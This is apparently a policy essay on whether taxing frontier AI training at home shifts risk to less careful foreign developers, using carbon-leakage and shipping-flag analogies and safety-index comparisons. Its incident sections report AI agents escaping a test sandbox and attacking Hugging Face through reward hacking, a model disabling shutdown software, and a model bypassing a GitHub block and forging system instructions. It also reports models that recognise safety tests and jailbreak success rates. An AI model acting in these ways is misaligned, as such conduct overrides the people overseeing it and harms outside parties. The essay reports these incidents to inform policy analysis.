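### When a carbon tariff stops companies from moving

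A carbon tariff charges imports for the carbon emitted in making them. An export rebate refunds the domestic carbon price on goods sold abroad. The EU has applied a carbon tariff since January 2026 but so far has no export rebate. *Carbon Tariffs, Emissions Leakage, and Production Relocation* (Ma and Yomogida, 2026) examines whether the two measures together would stop a company from moving its plant to escape a carbon tax.

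The model has two companies that make the same product and sell it in two countries, North and South. Only the North taxes carbon. The northern company emits e₁ per unit of output and the southern company emits more, e₂. If the northern company moves its plant to the South, it pays a fixed cost and then produces more cheaply, but it keeps its cleaner technology.

Suppose the North raises its tax and its tariff by the same amount. The charge on the northern company's own emissions reduces its sales in the North in proportion to 2e₁, while the charge on its rival's emissions raises those sales in proportion to e₂. If the rival emits more than twice as much per unit of output (e₂ > 2e₁), the northern company gains wherever its plant is. It gains more from a plant in the South, where lower costs let it sell more, so a higher tax makes moving more attractive even with the tariff and the rebate.

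The remedy works only when the rival's emissions intensity is less than twice the northern company's (k is below 2). The combined charge then hurts the northern company more in the South than in the North, so raising the tax gives it less reason to move. A tariff without a rebate is less reliable, because the tax still makes exports from the North more expensive.

Ma and Yomogida cite European Commission figures that show how this might apply to steel. Mills emit 1.04 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel in the EU, 1.58 in China (about 1.5 times the EU figure) and 2.70 in India (2.6 times). Under the model's threshold of 2, the remedy would discourage an EU mill from moving if its only competitor were Chinese, but not if it were Indian. That threshold depends on there being one company in each country.

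When the remedy fails, relocation lowers global emissions. Lower costs let the relocated company add two units of output for each one its rival loses, so global emissions change in proportion to 2e₁ − e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the company's and the rival's emissions per unit of output. Emissions fall when the rival is more than twice as dirty as the company.

If the northern company stays put and there is no tariff, the same threshold has the opposite effect. The northern company cuts two units for each one its rival adds, as in the first row of Ritz's table, so global emissions rise when the rival is more than twice as dirty.

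For AI, this means that a government may be wrong to treat a developer's departure as the worst result. If a careful developer moves abroad with its staff and safeguards intact and wins customers from a much more careless one, risk could fall. Risk could rise if the government keeps the careful developer at home under a heavy tax and it loses customers to the careless one. The benefit of moving depends on the developer staying as careful afterward. In the steel model, the equivalent is true by assumption, but it is less certain for a company that has just escaped the rules that made it careful. Shipping offers some evidence on this.

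### Ships and their flags

Every merchant ship has a flag state, the country that registers it and is responsible for enforcing safety rules on board. Some countries run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships and which critics call flags of convenience. An owner can change a ship's flag without changing the ship or its route, much as an AI developer might move its legal home and leave its chips where they are.

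After the tanker Prestige sank off Spain under the Bahamian flag, Seafarers International Research Centre's *In the Wake of Further Oil Disasters, New Study Highlights Failing Flags* quoted the researcher Nik Winchester on the weakness of this system. He said registries had "the freedom to define a regulatory environment in any way they see fit".

Accident records support part of the criticism. *Who is safe and who is at risk* (Li and Wonham, 1999) compared how often ships in 36 large fleets were total losses over 20 years. It found that ships in open registries tended to be substandard, though some open registries had quite acceptable records. *The safety and quality of open registers* (Li, 1999) found that losses in open registries were above the world average except in Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Barbados. *Flag states and safety* (Alderton and Winchester, 2002) used the Lloyd's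 casualty database for 1997 to 1999 and also found a worse record for flags of convenience, with large differences among them.

In Li and Wonham's data, developing maritime countries as a group had a better safety record than developed ones, and some developed countries did worse than the world average. A country's wealth or reputation would have been a poor way to estimate how dangerous its ships were.

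Alderton and Winchester concluded that the newest and fastest-growing open registries were the most likely to have poor records, and they blamed the registries' pursuit of profit. If ships leaving a strict flag go mainly to those registries, the average record of all open registries understates the risk of the move. A country trying to attract AI developers could present the same problem, since it would have a reason to keep its rules light.

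A flag with a bad safety record may attract owners whose ships were already in poor condition, so the record doesn't prove that the flag makes ships less safe. Owners from traditional maritime countries tend to move good ships to foreign flags, while owners from countries with open registries tend to move poor ones. The first pattern is mildly encouraging for AI, because it suggests that a company can leave a strict country to cut costs without being careless. But none of these comparisons follows the same ship before and after it changed flag, so we can't tell whether owners stay as careful after the move.

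### How port inspections changed the incentive

Countries that depend on foreign ships use port state control to check them without the flag state's help. Inspectors board foreign ships in harbour and can detain any that don't meet the required standards. An owner who saves money by choosing a lax flag may lose those savings if the ship is detained. Inspectors also check ships more often if they have been detained before.

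Many open registries now do well under this system. Shipping Australia's *New flag performance rankings reveal false narratives of nationalists and anti-shipping lobbies* names the Cayman Islands, the Marshall Islands, Malta, Bermuda and Liberia among the good performers on the inspectors' white list. The industry body argues that ships' performance has no link to whether their registry is open. The transport workers' federation ITF is much more critical and says some flag states regularly fail to meet their obligations under the law of the sea.

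Li found that detention rates and loss rates were highly correlated, so a good ranking probably reflects safety to some extent. It is harder to show that inspections produced the improvement. Liberia and the Marshall Islands already had better records than the world average in Li's data, so their places on the white list don't show that lax flags reformed. Inspections have a measurable effect on a ship's chance of a very serious casualty, but not on its chance of a lesser one.

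Inspectors also miss many dangerous ships. According to the shipping newspaper TradeWinds, more than 70 percent of ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected that year. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of all ships went uninspected. But researchers thought that a model that relied more on the kinds of ship that have serious accidents, and less on detention history, could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss.

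Port inspection works because a ship has to enter the harbour to do business there. A country could likewise test foreign AI models before letting anyone sell them on its territory, and a developer that wanted those customers would have to take more care. This would give the country less control over models than port inspection gives it over ships, because a model can cause a global catastrophe without its developer ever selling it there, possibly even before release, while the developer is still using it in-house.

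### Which features frontier AI shares

Frontier AI matches Babiker's first two assumptions well. A few large developers watch each other closely. A developer pays the large cost of training a model once, so the average cost per customer falls as more people use the model. A foreign developer that gains customers has more revenue to pay for its next training run, while the taxed developer has less.

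The assumption of identical products fits AI models less well. Customers will pay extra for a more capable model, and governments and companies may refuse to use one from a rival country. But several models may be good enough for routine work, and rapid switching on OpenRouter in mid-2026 suggests that many users have no strong loyalty. *Assessment of the degree of carbon leakage* found the largest responses to price in industries whose products differ least, so leakage from an AI tax would probably be higher if models became more alike.

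Frontier AI training lacks some of the protections against leakage that the IPCC lists for heavy industry. Cement is heavy and expensive to ship, whereas a developer can serve a model to customers on another continent at little extra cost. A tax on frontier training also covers only a few companies, and if they lose their business to foreign rivals, the tax base has no large immobile sector to make up for the loss.

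The biggest difference that could make leakage smaller for AI is that foreign developers can't expand freely. In Ritz's model, unregulated companies can make as much as they want at the same cost per unit, and in Babiker's, new companies can enter the industry. A Chinese developer that wins American customers still needs chips that export controls are meant to keep from it. If its chip supply is fixed, it might serve those customers by training less, and activity leakage could be far below the 50 percent or more in Ritz's table. If the controls failed, Ritz's model would describe AI much better.

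A heavy tax on American training would lower the rental price of chips, which plays roughly the same role as fuel prices do in carbon leakage. Some carbon models also allow clean technology to spread abroad, which can make leakage negative. Leakage could also be negative in AI, but for a different reason, since followers have less to copy when the leader slows down.

The leakage percentages for steel, cement and whole economies therefore cannot be used as estimates for AI. Chip supply alone could move activity leakage from one end of Ritz's table to below zero, and no carbon study includes a comparable limit on foreign producers' growth.

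## How far care differs between developers and between countries

People who fear that a one-country tax would backfire usually assume that k is above 1, because they expect training to move from the leading US companies to developers who take less care. Others think care depends more on the company than on the country, so k could be above or below 1, depending on which companies lose training and which gain it. Some evidence supports each view, but much of it concerns what companies publish rather than how carefully they train.

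### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Not every expert graded every area, and each chose how to weight the indicators. The overall score averages the six areas on the US university scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

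| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | 0.88 | F | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C− | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D− | F | F |
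| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The scores partly support the view that training is done less carefully when it leaves the leading US companies. The top three companies score well above the rest, especially in risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and access for outside testers. This area is the most closely related to catastrophic risk, and all three Chinese companies failed it. If we count Google DeepMind as American, the US companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74.

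Anthropic and xAI are 2.01 points apart, almost twice the gap between the two national averages. xAI also scored below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and the three companies with failing overall grades come from three different regions. Mistral came last even though the European Union has some of the world's strictest AI rules. A country's reputation was a poor guide to the safety of its ships, and it may be no better a guide to the safety of its AI developers.

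The index would give reason to expect k to be above 1 if a US tax led Anthropic to train less and DeepSeek to train more, but not if it mainly reduced training at xAI and Z.ai took over the customers. The index leaves out ByteDance and Moonshot (the developer of the Kimi models), though training could move to either.

Some of the difference in scores reflects openness rather than care. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't check companies' claims independently. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those ten is whether the company answered the institute's questions. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer them. To make the comparison fairer, the institute gave the experts a description of Chinese regulation in each area.

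Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and that its panel includes several researchers who share its concerns. Those concerns probably lower every company's grade more than they change the ranking. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself dangerous.

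This is a fair point about a bank that adapts a model for its own staff, but it doesn't help with a user who wants no controls. When a developer releases a model's weights openly, outsiders can study the model more closely, but anyone who runs it can remove its safeguards, and the developer can never recall it.

### What Chinese developers publish

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. According to The Indian Express, it examined 857 models that nine leading companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

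A result counted only if it was specific, such as the outcome of a test for harmful output or for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safeguards. A general claim that the company had evaluated the model did not count.

The low percentage may make the companies look more careless than they are. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions, so a developer that tested its best model thoroughly and released it in ten sizes would score only 10 percent. The count also includes 116 research models and goes back to a time when few models could have done much damage. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety.

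The count included no comparable figure for US developers, so it doesn't show how much less the Chinese companies disclose. It also doesn't prove that they skipped testing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a Chinese testing programme that has run since 2024 and recruits companies through an industry alliance. A search of developers' own documents could easily miss such tests.

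More worryingly, SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model along with public tests for all three main dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The leading US companies publish safety reports or model cards for some of their major launches. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* had made a similar complaint in December 2025 about DeepSeek V3.2, whose documentation mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer acknowledged that the model might have been tested privately and thought it probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

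These habits can change quickly. In August the newsletter Inferential Gap (2026) reported that Z.ai had just made, within little more than a month, two of the most significant frontier-safety moves by any Chinese developer. Both came too late to be included in the index.

### What Chinese rules require

Most of the binding rules on Chinese developers address dangers other than those from a model's capabilities. To register a chatbot with the internet regulator, a developer has to train it to reflect "core socialist values", according to ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*. Other rules require labels on AI-generated content. SemiAnalysis found that the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. The rules do not require frontier developers to assess the risks from a model's capabilities, or to publish such an assessment.

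China also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, though not to the public, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. The previous edition of the safety index found that China's rules on labelling and incident reporting gave its companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators, as quoted in Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

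Strict regulation has not always produced strong safeguards. In late 2025, staff at the China Media Project used a simple jailbreak to get instructions for making weapons and drugs from DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that the trick was three years old and that OpenAI had blocked it long ago. It also cites DeepSeek's own finding that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. The difference between DeepSeek and Alibaba is another sign that safeguards vary among Chinese developers.

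On 14 September 2026 a national standards committee published a new version of China's AI safety framework. It warns that models may obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing them and hide what they can do. The leading US companies worry about much the same dangers. But SemiAnalysis notes that the framework creates no mandatory duties tied to a model's capability.

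When Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) examined China's official counterpart to the British and American AI institutes in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. But *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a forum post, argues that the Chinese government already has the legal tools to make companies publish safety policies and follow them.

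US law on catastrophic risk is also limited. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes a June executive order that gives the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release, but only if the developer agrees. California goes further by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents, including stolen model weights and loss of control.

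The top US companies' lead in risk assessment seems to come mostly from voluntary practices. If a tax leads a developer to move its own training abroad, it can keep those practices, since few of them depended on US law. But it can also drop them at home, and the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier promises to pause.

### Tests of Chinese models

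Outside testers can examine a model even if its developer publishes nothing. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested DeepSeek's models against leading US ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the US models to follow malicious instructions planted by attackers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents these results alongside the US commerce secretary's statement that American AI dominates. DeepSeek has since replaced all of its models in that comparison.

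CAISI's results were more mixed a year later, when it tested a model from another Chinese developer. In the *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, and none of the publicly available attacks hijacked it. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, but far more than US models did. It never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working software exploits in ten test tasks.

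The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda, so other testers' results would be useful. But CAISI gave GLM-5.2 good marks, which suggests it was not simply looking for faults.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group with roots at Tsinghua University, published an assessment of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that autumn. It ran 34 evaluations through the public interface, with no money or special access from DeepSeek. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one involving blackmail. But when warned of a coming shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software 39 percent of the time. The rate fell to 2 percent when the model was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In a long task, it also stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite orders not to interfere.

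These results come from The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun's chief executive told the state-run Global Times that they show problems common to all large models rather than faults specific to DeepSeek. According to the Straits Times article, V4.1 matched or came close to the leading closed models in several areas. If that's right, the difference in care between DeepSeek and the US companies has shrunk since 2025, at least for the behaviour Fangcun tested.

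Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, so it may behave differently in normal use. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports the same problem in several other Chinese models. A developer's test results could therefore improve without its model becoming any safer.

Progress also depends on the type of danger. In May 2026 Concordia AI, which monitors frontier AI risks, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Using a single k for both dangers could hide a large difference between them.

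### Intrusions by US companies' agents

Even the developers with the best safety grades have had serious failures. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents in a closed environment when they broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI attributed this largely to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing it as intended. Colville adds that Anthropic has disclosed security incidents involving its own agents. According to The Indian Express, Australia has reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal.

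These two companies have the highest scores in the index, so a company can score well and still lose control of a model during testing. The index's reviewers also found that none of the nine companies had run controlled trials on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people cause harm. OpenAI said its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testers finished their work. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) adds that outside testers can't stop a US company from releasing a model, so the public has to take the developer's word that it is safe.

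If training at home is more dangerous than it looked, k, the ratio of foreign to home risk intensity, is lower. Suppose an assessor of the base case responds to the intrusions by raising the home risk intensity from 1 to 1.5 and leaves the foreign figure unchanged. Then k falls from 3 to 2, and risk leakage falls from 120 to 80 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the case for a tax depends as much on judgements about American developers as on those about Chinese ones.

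The assessor might be wrong to leave the foreign figure unchanged. Colville found no Chinese technical paper that describes an agent escaping from a properly secured test environment or harming an outside party, and no outside evaluator has shown that either has happened. The lack of reports may not mean that Chinese developers are safer, because the public first heard about the OpenAI attack from its victim, Hugging Face, and Colville thinks neither a victim nor a developer in China could be relied on to speak out.

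Chinese developers report milder versions of the same behaviour. DeepSeek wrote that one of its models, after being denied access to the code-sharing site GitHub, reached it by another route, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Alibaba compared its latest model with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and found that Z.ai's was the most likely to try to leave its test environment. Every developer has trouble with reward hacking, so some of the difference in serious incidents may be due to capability rather than care. In that case, foreign developers should expect similar intrusions as their models improve, and k would rise again.

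### When weaker models offset weaker care

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the easiest case for judging how far a model's weaker capabilities make up for its developer's weaker care, because the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results.

In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another test gave them 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measured how far they could get in turning each flaw into an attack, up to running any code on the target. Kimi K3 did much worse than the best US models in both tests, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the work. The institutes had switched off some of the US models'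 safeguards to measure what the models could do, but those safeguards are on in the public versions.

To see how capability and care might offset each other, suppose that danger is proportional to a model's test score and doubles when care is half as good. The last column then shows how many times worse Moonshot's care would have to be for its training to be as dangerous as that of the best US developers.

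| Measure | Kimi K3 | Best US models | Care needed to cancel out the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 28.5 | 1.7 times worse |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 | 7 in 10 | 7 times worse |
| Most serious outcome in the browser test | 0 in 41 | 20 in 41 | No amount is enough |

The answer depends almost entirely on the measure used. Kimi K3's weakness matters a great deal if a catastrophe requires a complete attack on a well-defended target, but much less if partial help to a skilled attacker is enough. The institutes describe the results as preliminary, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

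Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argues that the model probably lacks dangerous cyber capabilities because it is behind the frontier. That seems right for worldwide attacks. But the institutes concluded from the one attack the model completed that, given initial access, it could break into small, poorly defended company systems by itself.

Chinese models are also improving quickly. GLM-5.2, released only a month before Kimi K3, reached step 11 on average in the same network test. If a tax let Chinese developers catch up, their models would no longer be weak enough to keep k low.

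### Why these measures give no value for k

The safety grades can rank companies, but they can't show that one is twice as likely as another to cause a catastrophe, because the zero on a grading scale is arbitrary. Anthropic's score divided by DeepSeek's is 5.7, well above the base case's break-even value of 2.5, so the tax would backfire if that ratio measured relative danger. But if the institute had scored an F as one point instead of zero and raised all other grades by one point, the scores would be 3.66 and 1.47. The ratio would then be just under 2.5, and the tax would no longer backfire, even though the companies' conduct would be the same.

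Test results are at least percentages, but they have a similar problem. In CAISI's tests, the rates for a single malicious request were 94 percent for DeepSeek's models and 8 percent for the US models, a ratio of about 12. But a determined attacker would try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 57 percent of the time against the US models and almost always against DeepSeek's, a ratio of only about 1.8. Neither ratio accounts for whether the answer is accurate, whether the attacker can act on it, or whether anyone would stop the attack.

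Counts of disclosures and incidents are even harder to use. A developer that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing looks careless in SemiAnalysis's figures, while concealing every intrusion makes a developer look safe in the public record. Some of the most important precautions also leave little public trace. For example, the safety index could not assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

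If training moved from one of the top three US companies to a Chinese rival with equally capable models, k would more likely than not be above 1. The risk-assessment grades, the missing tests for dangerous capabilities and the results on biology questions all support this. The evidence gives no good reason to expect the same if training left a less careful US company, or if the rival's models were much weaker.

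To estimate k better, testers would have to examine models from the companies that would shrink and those that would grow. They would test each model with the safeguards customers get and again without them, to separate capability from care. They would also need access to training logs to count escapes and near misses per unit of training, instead of waiting for companies to announce them.

Inspectors could check how well each developer protects its model weights, and whether its managers delayed the model, fixed it or released it anyway the last time a test went badly. Repeating the inspection as the developer loses its lead, or after it moves abroad, would show whether its care changes.

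Even with all this, someone would have to judge how often an escape or a successful misuse would grow into a worldwide catastrophe, since no such catastrophe has happened. Experts could give a range, and even a wide one might be enough if activity leakage were low.

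## What would bring risk leakage below 100 percent

In the base case, the tax cuts risk at home by 20 units but raises it abroad by 24, so risk leakage is 120 percent. Each row of the table changes one quantity and keeps the others at their base-case values.

| Quantity | Base case | Value at which leakage is 100 percent | Example | Risk leakage in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk intensity of the remaining home training | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 86 percent |
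| Training added abroad | 8 units | 6.7 units | 5 units | 75 percent |
| Risk intensity of the added foreign training | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 80 percent |
| Risk intensity of all foreign training | 3 | 2.9 | 2 | −70 percent |

These numbers are invented, like those in the base case, but they show that a small safety improvement is enough if it applies to a lot of training. Making the 80 units left at home 5 percent safer reduces risk by as much as making the 8 added units one-sixth safer.

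### Taxing risk instead of compute

A compute tax gives developers a reason to get more capability out of each chip but no reason to take more care, because a careless training run costs as much as a careful one. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* points out that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more efficient, and the danger may not shrink with it. If better methods let home developers recover half the capability they would have lost, along with half the danger, risk at home falls by 10 units instead of 20, and leakage doubles to 240 percent.

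If the charge falls when a developer takes more care, the tax can reduce risk at home both by cutting training and by making the remaining training safer. Suppose it still cuts training by 20 units but also makes the rest 10 percent safer. Risk at home falls by 28 units, from 100 to 72, and the 24 units of risk added abroad offset 86 percent of that reduction.

A government could do this by reducing or waiving the tax for developers whose models do well on set safety benchmarks, an approach Faivre and Cen describe. The benchmarks would need regular updates and monitoring, because developers would learn to pass them. If half of the 10 percent improvement existed only in the test scores, real leakage would be 100 percent, but a government that trusted the scores would calculate 86 percent. A discount also gives companies something to lobby for, and Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies have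 the money and expertise to shape exemptions and credits in their favour.

Exempting the compute that developers use for safety is a simpler step. In one of the earlier examples from Jensen and colleagues, halving the spending on both safety and performance lowered the odds of avoiding disaster by about 16 percent. If the developer halves only its spending on performance, the odds rise by about 19 percent under the same formula. But deciding what counts as safety is difficult. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and a taxed developer would claim the exemption for as much of its work as possible.

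A government could also reward safety without taxing training. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. They propose a credit for safety research and incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. They claim this can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. An earlier draft, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, also included tax penalties that escalate when a developer fails to comply. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* makes the political case for credits, arguing that they don't slow development or require senators to defend restrictions on US companies.

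If credits made all 100 units of home training 10 percent safer and nothing moved abroad, global risk would fall from 190 to 180, compared with 186 under the risk-based tax above. But credits can pay for research that a company would have done anyway, and help for customers increases demand for AI. If home developers responded by training 11 percent more, risk at home would return to where it started.

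Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often makes the world less safe. A tax discount is a kind of subsidy, so giving one to a company that is only slightly more careful than its rivals may do harm.

### When developers underestimate the danger

Even a well-measured risk tax may not work properly on a developer that disagrees with the government about the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that can test a new AI system on some users before releasing it to everyone, and that is more optimistic than society about the harm the system does to others.

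One option is to charge the developer afterwards for whatever harm occurs. This works if the developer and society expect the same harm, but a more optimistic developer expects to pay less. In the earlier example of a $100 trillion catastrophe, a developer that puts the chance at one in 100 million instead of one in a million would expect to pay $1 million instead of $100 million. The developer also couldn't pay for such a catastrophe if it happened.

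An upfront charge based on the government's own estimate largely avoids this problem when the developer decides whether to release the system. It works less well for the trial, because an optimistic developer expects the trial to end in a profitable release, so it values the trial more than society does and includes too many users. The government would have to adjust the tax for the developer's beliefs, which it can't observe. If it asked, the developer could lower its bill by pretending to be more worried than it is. The best available tax on the number of users therefore suits an average developer, and leads some developers to test too much and others too little.

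### Reducing the training that moves

If foreign training grows by 5 units instead of 8, risk abroad rises by 15 units and leakage is 75 percent. The policy a government needs to prevent the other 3 units of training depends on who would have done them.

A country can discourage its own developers from moving their runs abroad by taxing them wherever they train. This requires foreign sites to report their training, and it fails if a developer can change its legal home. It also doesn't cover foreign rivals, whose training is the more dangerous part of the problem. In an earlier variant of the base case, the taxed developers did 5 of the 8 added units at a risk intensity of 1.2, and rivals did the other 3 at an intensity of 3. Leakage was 75 percent. If the developers give up their 5 units, leakage falls to 45 percent. If they bring those units home and pay the tax, it falls only to 60 percent.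 Stopping the rivals' 3 units instead would reduce it to 30 percent.

A country can also tax AI where companies sell it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that revenue from a levy on the value of AI used in a country does not depend on where the servers are, whereas revenue from a tax on compute or on the provider does. Under such a levy, foreign developers have no tax advantage with customers in the taxing country. But they could still win customers elsewhere, and a tax on sales would not cover a dangerous model that its developer uses only in-house. To target catastrophic risk, the rate would have to depend on how the developer trained the model, as a carbon tariff depends on how a mill made the steel.

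Widening the group of taxing countries reduces leakage in two ways: training has fewer places to go, and the tax can cut more of the dangerous training. Faivre and Cen expect coordinated taxes to leak less for the first reason. Suppose countries with 10 of the 30 foreign units join the tax and cut their training by 2 units, while the remaining countries add 5. Risk inside the larger group falls by 26 units and risk outside it rises by 15, so leakage is 58 percent. The result depends on who joins. If Britain joined a US tax, American developers would have one fewer place to move to, but Chinese developers would be as free to expand as before.

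Limiting the supply of chips restricts rivals directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries whose rules on frontier AI have passed an international inspection could import advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identifier in a registry, and auditors would check at random that chips were still where their owners said. Belfield thinks this is feasible partly because many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas controlled nuclear goods each have six to 59 manufacturers.

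He also says the plan assumes that better AI will keep requiring more compute in large, visible data centres. It would be much less useful if developers found far more efficient methods, or learned to spread a training run across many small sites. A country that could make enough advanced chips itself would not need to join. The agreement would also have to cover rented computers, since a developer can use chips without importing them.

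Tighter limits could also make rivals less careful. Suppose chip controls hold foreign growth to 5 units, but the affected developers rush in response, making all foreign training 5 percent more dangerous. Risk abroad then rises by about 20 units instead of 15, and leakage returns to just over 100 percent.

### Raising care abroad

If only the 8 added units of training have a risk intensity of 2 instead of 3, risk abroad rises by 16 and leakage is 80 percent. If all foreign training improves by the same amount, risk abroad falls from 90 to 76 and leakage is −70 percent, even though foreign developers train more than before.

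Most of that reduction in global risk comes from the improvement rather than the tax. Without the tax, the improvement would have cut global risk from 190 to 160, and adding the tax lowers it only to 156. The −70 percent fairly measures the tax's effect only if the tax caused the improvement, for example by funding it or by prompting other countries to act.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) has the most detailed plan for making AI development more careful in many countries. It proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would need adequate rules on AI and the ability to enforce them. Its own regulator would inspect its developers, although a small country could ask the organisation to do this instead.

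In the version they sketch, each country would license large training runs, the companies that conduct them and the data centres that host them. A data centre would lose its licence if it rented computers to an unlicensed developer. This goes further than port inspection does for ships, because it covers a model before it is sold, including during training.

Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade limits a condition of certification. A country would then have to enforce the rules to keep its access to the market, so no government would need the political will to punish each violation.

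Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and the US government can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short. Trager and colleagues note that accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. They also report that the share of countries complying with international recommendations on money laundering rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. Both trends are encouraging, but flying became safer for many reasons besides audits, and a country can comply with the recommendations without greatly reducing money laundering.

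The plan depends on a few large markets. Trager and colleagues think that if one left, others might follow, and the agreement could weaken or collapse. They also acknowledge that software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods. This matters for Chinese models in particular, because many are free to download. A developer with enough customers at home, or one that works for its country's military, would have less reason to care about certification. The plan does not cover military AI.

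Inspectors who learn how a leading developer trains its models could pass the methods to competitors. Trager and colleagues therefore leave inspection to national regulators, but other countries must then trust those regulators to do their job.

A leading developer could instead give its safety methods away without a treaty, and a foreign developer might adopt a method that costs little and doesn't slow it down. But in Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer that believes safety is cheap sees less need to invest in it. If foreign developers overestimated how well a shared method worked, they could take less care than before.

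The leader could offer to share some of its technology if the follower agrees to drop out of the race, a bargain studied in work by Stafford and Trager that Jensen and colleagues cite. The leader has reason to offer this only if it is far enough ahead in capability, so a tax that used up most of its lead could make the bargain harder to reach.

### Spending the revenue on safety

The tax could pay for safety research that every developer can use. In the base case, leakage would fall to 100 percent if this research made training everywhere just over 2 percent safer. That is a smaller improvement than would be needed if only home training or only foreign training became safer.

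The US government spends little on such work. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at NIST, the US standards agency, in the 2026 budget year, including up to $10 million for CAISI. NIST asked for $73 million for the following year. If a tax raised $1 billion a year, it would bring in almost 14 times what NIST requested.

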